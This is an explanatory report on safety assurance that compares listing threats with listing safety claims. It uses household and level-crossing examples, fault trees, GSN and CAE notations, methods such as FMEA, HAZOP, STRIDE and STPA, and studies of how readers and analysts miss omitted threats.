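# Listing threats and listing safety claims: what each method misses and how assurance cases use both

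## Threats, hazards, claims and assurance cases

Safety assurance means showing that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers do this for aircraft, reactors, medical devices and software, and security specialists do a version of it against attackers. One basic method is to list what could go wrong and address each item. The other is to list what must be true for the system to be safe and look for evidence for each claim.

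A family leaving for a holiday can check their house either way. If they list ways in, they might write that a burglar could force the back door, pick the front lock, climb the drainpipe to the bathroom window, or find the spare key under the flowerpot. Next to each they put an answer: a bolt, a better lock, a catch on the window, a neighbour who keeps the key. If they list what must be true, they might write that every outside door is locked, that no ground-floor window opens from outside, and that only the family and the neighbour hold keys. Next to each claim they put the evidence, such as having walked round the house and tried the handles.

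The two lists largely overlap. The back door, for example, is on both, once as a way in and once as a lock that somebody must turn. The statement about keys makes the family think of the previous tenant, who may have kept a copy and who is not on the list of ways in. The bathroom window is only on the list of ways in, because the statement about windows covered only the ground floor. An old coal hatch behind the bins that everyone has forgotten would be on neither list.

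### Hazards and threats

A hazard is a state or source from which harm can come, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a leaking gas pipe in a house. A threat is a way harm could come about. In security the word implies an adversary, so a burglar is a threat but the gas pipe is not.

Safety engineers talk mostly about hazards because they worry mostly about failures and accidents, such as a stuck valve, a false sensor reading or a tired operator pressing the wrong button. Engineers can estimate the rate of many such failures from tests and service records, and they may accept a hazard once the estimated rate is low enough. This kind of estimate is unreliable for an adversary, who adapts to defences. If a homeowner strengthens the front door, for example, burglars may try the back door instead, so last year's record of break-ins is a poor guide to the risk at the back.

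In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British professional network for people who work on such systems. Its Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) contains a worked example about whether "all threats have been identified", but the glossary defines neither threat nor hazard. When this report contrasts listing threats with listing claims, "threat" includes hazards.

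A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities. The family's threat model is probably a passing thief with a crowbar and ten minutes to spare. They use it to draw up their threat list, which records each threat they found, with either a response or a reason for setting it aside. The model strongly influences what goes on the list, so someone who pictures a stranger with a crowbar is unlikely to include a former tenant with a key.

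### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety claim is a statement about a system or its surroundings that can be true or false, and the conclusion that the system is safe depends on it. A claim list is a set of such claims that together are said to be enough for safety. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, whose definition the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adopts in its guidance, defines a claim more strictly. It requires an unambiguous definition of the property in question, and limits on both the property's value and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The house is secure" meets none of these requirements. "No ground-floor window opens from outside while the family is away in August" comes closer, but it sets no limit on the uncertainty.

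The same guidance follows ISO Guide 51 in defining safety as freedom from risk of harm "which is not tolerable". Somebody therefore has to decide what is tolerable before a claim of safety has a definite meaning. The guidance defines evidence as objective artefacts offered in support of a claim. Test reports, inspection records and calculations all qualify.

An assumption is a claim that people rely on without offering evidence for it. Some assumptions are written down. For example, the family could write "the neighbour is honest" at the foot of the page. Others are unstated, and nobody may have noticed them, such as the assumption that the neighbour's teenage son has not borrowed the key.

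### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The definition includes the setting because an infusion pump that is safe in a hospital ward may be dangerous in an ambulance.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into three elements: a claim that states the property, evidence about how engineers designed and built the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to support the claim. The argument is new, because older standards generally specify only the evidence a developer must produce and leave out the committee's reasons for considering it sufficient. Rushby's main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives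 for the most critical software without an explicit rationale for them. A developer who wants to use a different method must show that it meets the same safety objectives, which is hard when nobody has written down how the existing method meets them.

In an assurance case, the top claim rests on several subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, down to ones narrow enough for a test report or an inspection to support directly.

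The pattern of each step goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a way of describing how people argue outside mathematics. Its core parts are the claim, the data and the warrant. The claim is what the arguer wants others to accept, the data are the facts offered to support it, and the warrant is the reason for thinking that those facts support that claim. When the family pulls at the back door and it holds, the data are that it held, the claim is that somebody has locked it, and the warrant is that a door which resists a hard pull is locked.

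Toulmin added three more parts. Backing is whatever supports the warrant, such as long experience with doors. A qualifier is a word, such as "probably", that gives the strength of the conclusion. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the step from evidence to claim fails. For example, a wooden door swollen by wet weather also resists a hard pull. Safety engineers use a related term, defeater, for any reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step between them.

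Toulmin was interested in inductive arguments, which make their conclusion likely without proving it. In a deductive argument, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Hawkins (2025) says in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that safety arguments are mostly inductive and that the common notations for them all build on Toulmin's work.

Rushby agrees about the history but thinks the influence was unfortunate. He argues that Toulmin was concerned with fields like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and that Toulmin's approach gave up the separation between the form of an argument and its subject matter. Rushby wants every step from subclaims to claim to be deductive. All the uncertainty would then be at the bottom of the argument, where someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a subclaim as settled. At each step above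 that, a reviewer would at least know to check whether the claim follows from the subclaims. Rushby calls the proposal radical and says it remains to be seen whether it is feasible in practice. He and Hawkins disagree about how to treat the weakest point of a claim list, the step from "all of these are true" to "the system is safe".

### Two notations

Early safety cases were long prose documents, and reviewers had trouble finding the argument in them. Engineers now often draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard. Their parts correspond closely to those in Toulmin's model of argument.

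| Toulmin | CAE | GSN | The back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Somebody has locked the back door |
| Data | Evidence | Solution (circle) | A note that the door held when pulled |
| Warrant | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | A door that resists a hard pull is a locked door |

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines three further elements of GSN. Context gives information that a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, such as which model of a device the case is about. A justification explains why the author thinks a goal or strategy is acceptable. An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so GSN can mark only the assumptions that the author has noticed. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and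 justifications.

Rushby reproduces an example from an earlier edition of the standard, about the control system of an unnamed machine. One goal in the example is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". The strategy under this goal is "argument over each identified hazard", and each hazard has its own goal under the strategy. The goal for the first hazard is that the designers have eliminated it. The evidence, shown in a circle underneath, is formal verification, a mathematical check of the design.

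The same diagram contains an oval marked A, for assumption, with the text "all hazards have been identified". This is a completeness claim, meaning that every threat that matters has been identified. The strategy covers only hazards that somebody has found, so the argument for the safety of the whole machine depends heavily on this assumption, and the diagram includes no evidence for it. In the working group's guidance, nearly the same sentence appears as a goal, supported by a structured brainstorm and a register of the threats found in it. The notation allows an author either to argue for completeness or to assume it.

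In CAE, an engineer might draw a similar fragment as a claim that all identified hazards "are adequately managed in the hazard log", an argument node that explains the approach, and evidence nodes that link to the analysis reports. The claim's wording comes from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. According to Rushby, the notations differ mainly in emphasis. CAE users tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely more on the shape of the diagram to show it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the claim tree as a simplified version of GSN.

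Authors can leave out the reasoning node in either notation when they think the step is obvious. Rushby dislikes this in GSN because different readers may fill in different reasons. The GSN standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

### Where the two methods come from

For a long time people listed hazards after the accident. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Rushby's history presents this as typical of early safety law, in which a statute prescribed one known remedy for one known hazard. Such a law does not address kinds of accident that have not happened yet.

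In the twentieth century, engineers began to search for failures in advance. A United States military procedure of 1949 set out failure modes and effects analysis, in which an analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. In 1962, H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. In this method, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Software security specialists adopted the same kind of search but looked for attacks by adversaries instead of failures. In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft sorted the threats to the company's products into six kinds, a scheme known as STRIDE that programmers still use.

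The claims side has its roots in British regulation. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974, the same year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases built around goals, and the industry adopted them. Rushby reports that reportable accidents offshore fell by more than 75% within a decade, although other changes in those years could explain some or all of the fall.

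The explicit argument in safety cases came from the nuclear industry. British engineers had written safety cases for reactor designs since the Windscale fire of 1957, mostly as narratives about the design. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American type of reactor with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. The arguments were still hard to read. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid wrote in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could see its structure. York's work on GSN was partly a response to this problem.

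The two histories have always overlapped. A typical safety case had to contain evidence that the risks had been identified and controlled, so most claim lists have contained a threat list.

### What each list can miss

Rushby points out that to be certain a system is safe, someone would have to think of every circumstance it will meet and everything that could go wrong. Both may be infinite, but time and money are limited, so anyone writing either kind of list has to stop somewhere. Stopping a threat list too early makes the claim that it is complete false, while stopping a claim list too early leaves an inference gap, meaning that every claim on the list can be true and the system can still be unsafe.

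In practice, it matters which things people tend to leave off each list and whether someone working on the other list would find them. For the family's house, checking the claim about keys turned up the former tenant, and searching for ways in turned up the bathroom window, but neither method found the coal hatch.

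## Why the two lists would be equivalent if both were complete

If either of the family's lists had been complete, they could have worked out the other from it by logic alone.

### From claims to threats and back

Consider a railway level crossing with barriers that close the whole road on both sides of the track. The harm to prevent is a train hitting a road vehicle on the crossing. The engineers make three claims:

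- The barriers are down before any train reaches the crossing, and they stay down until it has gone.
- No vehicle is between the barriers when they finish coming down.
- No vehicle drives past a lowered barrier.

We assume for now that vehicles can reach the crossing only by the road. If all three claims are true, a train cannot hit a vehicle there, because the barriers are down when the train arrives, nothing was between them when they closed, and nothing has come in since.

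If a train hits a vehicle, at least one of the three claims was false, so a barrier was up, the barriers had trapped a vehicle, or a driver had gone round or through a barrier. These three possibilities are a complete but coarse list of threats. Each is a class of threats, and "a barrier was up" includes power cuts, failed sensors and signallers' mistakes without naming them.

The same reasoning works for any number of claims. If claims C1 to Cm together guarantee safety, then

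C1 and C2 and … and Cm → no harm.

An implication of this kind also holds backwards with both sides negated, so harm implies that the claims are not all true. By De Morgan's law, "not all true" is the same as "at least one false":

harm → (not C1) or (not C2) or … or (not Cm).

Conversely, suppose threats T1 to Tn are a complete list, meaning that no harm can happen unless at least one of them happens. Then the claims "T1 does not happen", "T2 does not happen" and so on are together enough for safety.

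However, a false claim does not imply harm. A driver may weave round the barrier and get clear with half a minute to spare, which makes the claim about drivers false but causes no collision. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) negate a safety argument with three claims joined by "and" to get three failures joined by "or", any one of which makes the system unsafe. They point out that this step is in general a fallacy, denying the antecedent, and is valid only if each claim is necessary for safety as well as the set being sufficient. The equivalence between the lists needs only sufficiency. It means that if harm occurs, at least one claim must be false, but it does not establish how often a false claim leads to harm.

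### Fault trees and success trees

Engineers' fault trees contain the same relation. The accident, called the top event, is at the top of the tree, basic events such as component failures are at the bottom, and gates connect them. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any input occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all its inputs occur.

For the level crossing, the top event is a collision, and an OR gate connects it to the raised barrier, the trapped vehicle and the driver who passes a lowered barrier. This is pessimistic because it assumes that any of these events always leads to a collision. The raised barrier might have an AND gate under it, because the barrier stays up only if the track sensor misses the train and the signaller, who watches by camera, fails to lower the barriers by hand.

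According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an analyst can turn a fault tree into its logical complement, a success tree, whose conditions guarantee that the undesired event will not occur. *Fault / Success Tree Analysis*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, describes the conversion as replacing each basic event with its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates. For the crossing, the success tree's conditions are that either the sensor detects the train or the signaller lowers the barriers, that no vehicle is trapped, and that no driver passes a lowered barrier.

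Reliability engineers call the items on the two lists minimal cut sets and minimal path sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) treats it as well known that the minimal cut sets of a system are the minimal path sets of its dual. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses this fact to find path sets by running a cut-set method on the tree with its gates swapped.

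A system can have different numbers of minimal cut sets and minimal path sets. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for querying fault trees, has an example with two minimal cut sets of two events each. To prevent the accident, an engineer has to block one event from each pair, and the four ways to choose give four minimal path sets. The crossing has three minimal cut sets but two minimal path sets, one relying on the sensor and the other on the signaller. So one complete threat list can correspond to several claim lists, each enough for safety.

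Swapping the gates cannot add anything that the analyst left out of the fault tree. The crossing's tree assumes that the barriers come down if the sensor or the signaller works. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case for a system with two redundant parts, A and B, must cover three situations: A working alone, B working alone, and both working, because they might interfere with each other. If the signaller's button cancels the automatic command, the barriers could rise when both the sensor and the signaller do their jobs. That accident is missing from the fault tree and therefore from the success tree.

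### Two upper limits on the probability of harm

Each list also gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, as long as the limit includes a term for whatever the list leaves out. Both limits hold because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

Any harm comes through a listed threat or an unlisted one, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm through T1) + … + P(harm through Tn) + P(harm through an unlisted threat).

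The sum may be too high, because it counts a collision twice if two threats contributed to it. The defence manual uses a similar sum to approximate an OR gate when the inputs are unlikely. But that sum includes only the inputs on the tree, so an analyst who treats it as the probability of an accident in effect assumes the unlisted term is zero.

On the claims side, either at least one claim is false or all of them are true, so

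P(harm) ≤ P(C1 is false) + … + P(Cm is false) + P(harm with every claim true).

The last term is the probability of harm through the inference gap. The limit from safety claims is usually looser than the limit from threats, because it counts every false claim as if it led to harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, apply the same inequality to assurance cases and call it the sum of doubts. Doubt is one minus confidence. If a set of claims logically entails a conclusion, the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims, even if the claims are not independent. The alternative, multiplying the confidences, assumes independence.

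Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a conclusion in two ways: by multiplying the confidence in each claim it rests on, and by adding up the doubts about those claims and subtracting the total from 100%. Their example has three subclaims and a fourth claim that the subclaims cover everything. With 99% confidence in each of the four, both methods give about 96%. With 90%, multiplying gives 66% and adding up the doubts gives 60%. Confidence falls quickly in a large argument. If every claim rests on four others and the bottom claims have 99% confidence, then after four levels multiplying gives 7% and adding up the doubts gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby think these figures probably understate the confidence a good case deserves, and they recommend using them to compare parts of an argument rather than to decide whether to accept it.

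Doubt about a claim also differs from the probability of an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two by multiplying the probability that a system has a dangerous fault by the probability that a faulty system fails when someone uses it. For example, if we are 90% confident that a system has no such fault, and tests show that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 uses, the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per use. The formula has no term for an inference gap because they define a system without dangerous faults as one that cannot fail dangerously. The gap is instead in the step from the listed claims to the claim that there are no such faults.

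An example with invented numbers for the crossing shows how much the leftover terms matter. Suppose that over a year there is a 0.1% chance that a barrier is up when a train arrives, a 0.3% chance that the barriers trap a vehicle as a train approaches, and a 0.6% chance that a driver passes a lowered barrier. Suppose also that one in a hundred of these lapses ends in a collision. The probabilities that each claim is false then add up to 1%, and the probabilities of a collision from each listed threat add up to 0.01%. Assume the leftover term is the same in both sums, since a collision with all three claims true must have a cause that is not on the threat list.

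| Invented case | Listed items | Leftover term | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, small leftover | 0.010% | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| Claims, small leftover | 1.000% | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| Threats, large leftover | 0.010% | 5.000% | 5.010% |
| Claims, large leftover | 1.000% | 5.000% | 6.000% |

If the leftover is small, halving the probability of every listed threat nearly halves the limit, from 0.011% to 0.006%. If the leftover is 5%, the same change lowers the limit only from 5.010% to 5.005%, so careful estimates for the listed threats are almost no help in judging how safe the crossing is.

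Usually nobody knows how large the leftover is. Rushby argues that engineers cannot estimate the gap in a claims argument, because if they knew anything about the missing claim they should already have added it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a strict assessor would therefore give such a step no confidence, although their software lets the user enter a value by hand. Rushby's argument goes a little too far. A regulator might know how often past safety cases had gaps without knowing what is missing from the latest one, though that rate is a weak guide to a new kind of system. Comparing the results of separate searches can also give an estimate of how many problems remain unfound.

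### The conditions for equivalence

The two lists are equivalent only if the claims are precise, because a vague claim has a vague negation. Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The argument that the light is OK rests on the claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. Someone then objects that the bulb might work now and burn out next week. The argument's author had taken "OK" to mean "OK now", so the claims never excluded an early failure. Bloomfield and colleagues fix this by defining "OK" as working now and for a stated time under a stated pattern of use, and by arguing for the present and the future separately.

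The same could happen with "the barriers are down". If a barrier sticks at thirty degrees, the person who wrote the claim may count it as down, while the person listing threats may leave out the fault because they think the claim covers it.

The step from the claims to safety also has to be deductive, so that true claims guarantee a safe system. If the claims only make safety likely, a collision does not prove that one of them was false, and their negations are no longer a complete threat list. Rushby says that an "almost" deductive step would become deductive if someone added a missing claim. For the crossing, the missing claim is that vehicles can reach it only by the road. If a farm track joined the road between the barrier and the rails, a tractor could drive on to the crossing with every barrier down and nothing trapped, and a train could hit it while all three claims were true.

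Some philosophers doubt that any claim about the physical world can be complete in this way. Rushby discusses the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. The law fails if something rigid encases the bar or if someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. He accepts that unknown exceptions may exist but still wants engineers to assert that the claims are enough. He argues that saying they are probably enough doesn't help anyone find the exceptions, whereas a definite assertion gives reviewers something to challenge. That is a good reason to make the assertion, but making it doesn't rule out any of the unknown exceptions.

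Finally, both lists must cover the same system within the same boundary. Rushby gives the example of an aircraft part that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, which is enough only if there are no other modes of operation. Analysts following the defence manual define the top event and the bounds of the analysis before they draw the tree. If one team at the crossing counts pedestrians and the other counts only vehicles, neither list is the negation of the other, even if each is complete for its own purpose. The boundary can also move after the work is finished. If the council builds a roundabout nearby, traffic may queue back over the rails, and the old evidence that the barriers do not trap vehicles would then no longer apply.

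### Why the lists differ in practice

In practice, people rarely write one list by negating the other. They search separately and start from different places.

A threat search starts from imagined events, such as a car stalling on the rails, ice on the road, or a driver following a satnav on to the track. This is often the easier way to begin. According to HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2013), a set of university lecture slides, people often find it easier to agree on what counts as a system failure than on what counts as success.

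A claims search starts from what the design relies on. Someone asks why the barriers are always down in time and finds that the sensor is a fixed distance up the line, which gives enough warning only if trains keep to the speed limit. They then add the claim "no train exceeds the limit" to the list. A person imagining collisions could easily miss this, because a speeding train looks like a danger to its own passengers rather than to a driver at a crossing. But a person working from the design documents may have no reason to think about satnavs.

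Engineers also have to examine the two leftover terms in different ways. For unlisted threats, they can check who took part in the search, which method they used, and whether accident records contain anything that the list lacks. Rushby expects this kind of evidence for a claim that nobody has overlooked a hazard. The evidence is indirect, because a competent team can follow a good method and still miss something.

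For the inference gap, a reviewer can test the argument itself. Rushby suggests imagining a situation in which the conclusion is false, then checking that at least one of the claims rules it out. None of the three claims rules out the tractor on the farm track, so the reviewer knows that a claim is missing. The test still depends on someone thinking of the tractor, but they need only look for collisions that leave all three claims true, which is a narrower search than asking what could go wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues also let a reviewer attach the exact negation of a claim to the argument, which they call an exact defeater, and try to refute that negation.

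### What an adversary changes

Accidents reveal omissions only by chance. A tractor might come out of the farm track a few times a week, and it would have to stall on the rails just as a train arrived. The omission could go unnoticed for decades, and it might add very little to the leftover term.

Someone who wants to wreck a train would look for a place like the farm track and park there at the right time. The probability of harm then depends mainly on whether that person can find the omission and is willing to use it, and little on how often tractors stall.

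Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways for something to go wrong and the engineers have blocked 99 of them. This reduces the risk of an accident by 99%, but an adversary who can keep trying without getting caught will eventually find the one that is still open.

Both inequalities still hold when there is an adversary, but engineers can no longer treat their terms as separate quantities to reduce one at a time. Cameras on the barriers may only move an attacker to the farm track. The term for the listed threat then falls, but the leftover term rises, and the total may hardly change. Multiplying confidences also becomes unsafe, because an attacker can make several claims false at once, for example by cutting the power to both the sensor and the signaller's camera.

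When engineers list safety claims, an attacker can look for a way to cause harm that leaves every claim true, or can make a claim false after the engineers have checked it. Publishing the safety argument may help the attacker do both, since it shows what the engineers relied on and, by omission, what they did not consider.

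## How threats are listed, and what the lists leave out

Engineers usually search for threats with a procedure that takes the parts of a system one at a time and asks the same questions about each. This is more thorough than asking a group of people what worries them, but it limits the list to the kinds of threat the questions can reveal. Five common procedures give quite different results for the level crossing, which has a track sensor, a signaller and a controller that works the barriers.

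### Component failures and deviations

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst fills in a table with a row for each way a component can fail. For the crossing, one row would cover a track sensor that fails to register a train. The controller then gets no message, so the barriers are still up when the train arrives. The only safeguard is the signaller with the camera, so the analyst might recommend a second sensor.

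Many analysts also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to rank the rows. If the missed train scores 10, 2 and 5, the product is 100. A trivial fault that happens constantly could score 2, 10 and 5, which also gives 100, so analysts need to use some judgment when they read the ranking.

Every row of an FMEA starts with a component failure, so the method misses accidents in which every component works, such as the one where the signaller's button cancels the automatic command. FMEA also treats failures one at a time, so an analyst needs a fault tree to study failures that occur together, such as a dead sensor and a fogged camera.

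A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A team divides a drawing of the plant into sections, states what each section is meant to do, and combines that intention with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For a pipe that should carry coolant to a reactor, "no" means no coolant flows and "reverse" means it flows backwards. The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what harm would follow, and what protects against it.

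At the crossing, the intention might be that the barriers start to fall 30 seconds before the train arrives. The guide word "late" prompts the team to look for reasons they might start only 20 seconds before. One reason is a train that exceeds the speed limit, which the team can find almost directly from the guide word.

HAZOP cannot identify an accident in which everything goes as the designers intended. In 1968 an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, and 11 people died. The crossing had worked as designed, but the transporter was too long and slow to clear the rails in the warning time the design allowed.

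### Attacks

Microsoft's STRIDE scheme is for software and assumes an adversary. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe its four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. The analyst draws the system, matches each part of the drawing to categories of threat, looks for specific threats in each category, and documents what they find.

The drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities (people and outside systems that exchange data with the system), processes (programs that handle the data), data stores (places that keep it) and data flows (routes it takes). Each kind of part has its own threat categories to check.

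| Category | Parts to check | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | External entities, processes | Someone poses as the signaller |
| Tampering | Data flows, data stores, processes | Someone alters the sensor's message on its way |
| Repudiation | External entities, processes | The signaller denies having raised the barriers, and there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Data flows, data stores, processes | Someone copies the camera pictures |
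| Denial of service | Data flows, data stores, processes | Someone floods the controller with messages |
| Elevation of privilege | Processes | A cleaner's account gains the signaller's powers |

Suppose the sensor sends its messages to the controller by radio. The radio link is a data flow, so the analyst checks it for tampering, among other things. Microsoft's method provides 12 trees of template threats, and the analyst goes through them to see which apply. If nothing protects the link, someone with a transmitter could replace "train approaching" with "line clear", and the controller would leave the barriers up.

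The analyst looks only for attacks on what is in the diagram, so a STRIDE threat list cannot include ice on the road. It also cannot include an attack in which someone parks a lorry on the rails, because the lorry does not exchange data with anything.

An attack tree, a method popularised by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in 1999, would include the lorry. It looks like a fault tree, but its top event is an attacker's goal. For the crossing, the goal could be to cause a collision. One branch is to park a vehicle on the rails. Another is to keep the barriers up, which requires both jamming the radio link and covering the camera.

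The analyst can put a cost on each step. If jamming the link costs £300 and covering the camera costs £20, keeping the barriers up costs £320, because the attacker has to do both. If the tools to steal a lorry cost £100, the cheapest way to cause a collision costs £100, because the attacker can choose either branch. Cameras and encryption would not change that figure.

An attack tree includes only attacks that serve the goal at its top. A gang might want to hold the barriers down so that the police cannot follow them across the railway. This attack causes no collision, so it would appear only if somebody had drawn a second tree for it.

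### Unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as a problem of control. A component failure is only one of the ways in which a system can lose control of a dangerous process. The analysis has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the crossing, the loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is a vehicle on the rails when a train arrives.
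2. The team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The controller and the signaller both command the barriers, one using the sensor and the other using the camera.
3. For each command, the team asks when it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it for too long. One unsafe control action is that the controller raises the barriers while a train is approaching.
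4. The team looks for scenarios that explain how this could happen. The signaller sees the train and presses the button a second after the automatic command. The controller treats the second command as a cancellation and raises the barriers.

This is the accident that FMEA could not produce. Engineers can also reword each unsafe control action as a claim that it never happens.

STPA depends on the losses and controllers the team names at the start. If nobody lists damage to a nearby river as a loss, the team will not look for a collision that spills a tanker's load into the water. If the team leaves the farmer out of the control structure, it will not examine his commands, and the tractor on the farm track will stay off the list.

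### Five kinds of omission

Some threats fall outside the method's categories. STRIDE users had this problem with machine learning systems, which attackers can target through their training data. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes an extension by Mauri and Damiani, who added assets from data collection, model training and deployment. They define how each kind of asset can fail and derive threats from the security property that the failure violates. The new categories help with known attacks, but they are still a fixed set.

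Other threats are outside the boundary drawn around the system. The farm track is one example. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) includes another, levees, in a list of things that experts overlook. People feel safe behind a levee and build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one destroys so much more that the average yearly loss rises. An engineer who studies only whether the levee will hold would miss this.

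Harm can also come from interactions in which no part fails. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief signal that the leg sensors produced as the legs unfolded. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as their designers expected, and the software followed its specification.

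Lists leave out a fourth kind of threat because someone who thought of it, or of the class it belongs to, assumed that it could not happen or that another team was dealing with it. That assumption may be wrong, or may become wrong later.

Finally, lists leave out threats that nobody has yet imagined. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the insecticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered its side effects. They also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied flood-plain residents in the 1960s and described their inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The residents tended to treat the largest recent flood as the largest possible one.

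A reviewer can see a threat that makes no sense and cross it out, but nothing in the list shows that the analyst forgot one. If an analyst lists 40 threats, a reviewer can't tell from the list alone whether the system has 40 or 120.

### What readers notice

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a list leaves something out, using a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. It also had a seventh branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

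Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two trees with three of the main branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. The causes in the removed branches now belonged under "all other problems", so anyone who noticed they were missing should have raised the estimate for that branch. The researchers also gave the full tree and one of the pruned trees to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

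| Participants and branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other", if readers had adjusted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first student group, the share assigned to "other" should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall than people who saw the full one did, so a shorter list of threats can make a system look safer.

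Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same three branches removed, the students made about 16% of the necessary adjustment and the mechanics about 41%. The difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports the difference, finding that people with more knowledge of the domain were more accurate but still did not adjust completely. Expertise probably helps, but even a mechanic who has dealt with hundreds of faulty starters can underestimate what is missing from a tree without a starting system.

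Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, set out to separate three of the possible reasons for this, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause on the page comes to mind more easily than one that is not. Credibility means that readers assume a tree contains the main causes because somebody took the trouble to draw it. That assumption is usually sensible, but it makes readers poor at checking whether the author forgot anything.

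A car that won't start is also an easy case, because anyone who has owned an old car could have named some of the missing causes. Reviewers of a new kind of system have less experience to draw on.

### What analysts overlook

Scandariato and colleagues measured what people leave out when they list threats. Over three years they had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. The students worked in 14 teams and had training, about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's catalogue of threats. Before marking the teams' reports, security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system.

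In the first two years, the average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. About 19% of reported threats were wrong, and teams missed 64% of the threats they should have found. In the third year, the system already had some security controls, and both error rates were slightly higher, at 24% and 69%. Results varied a lot between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

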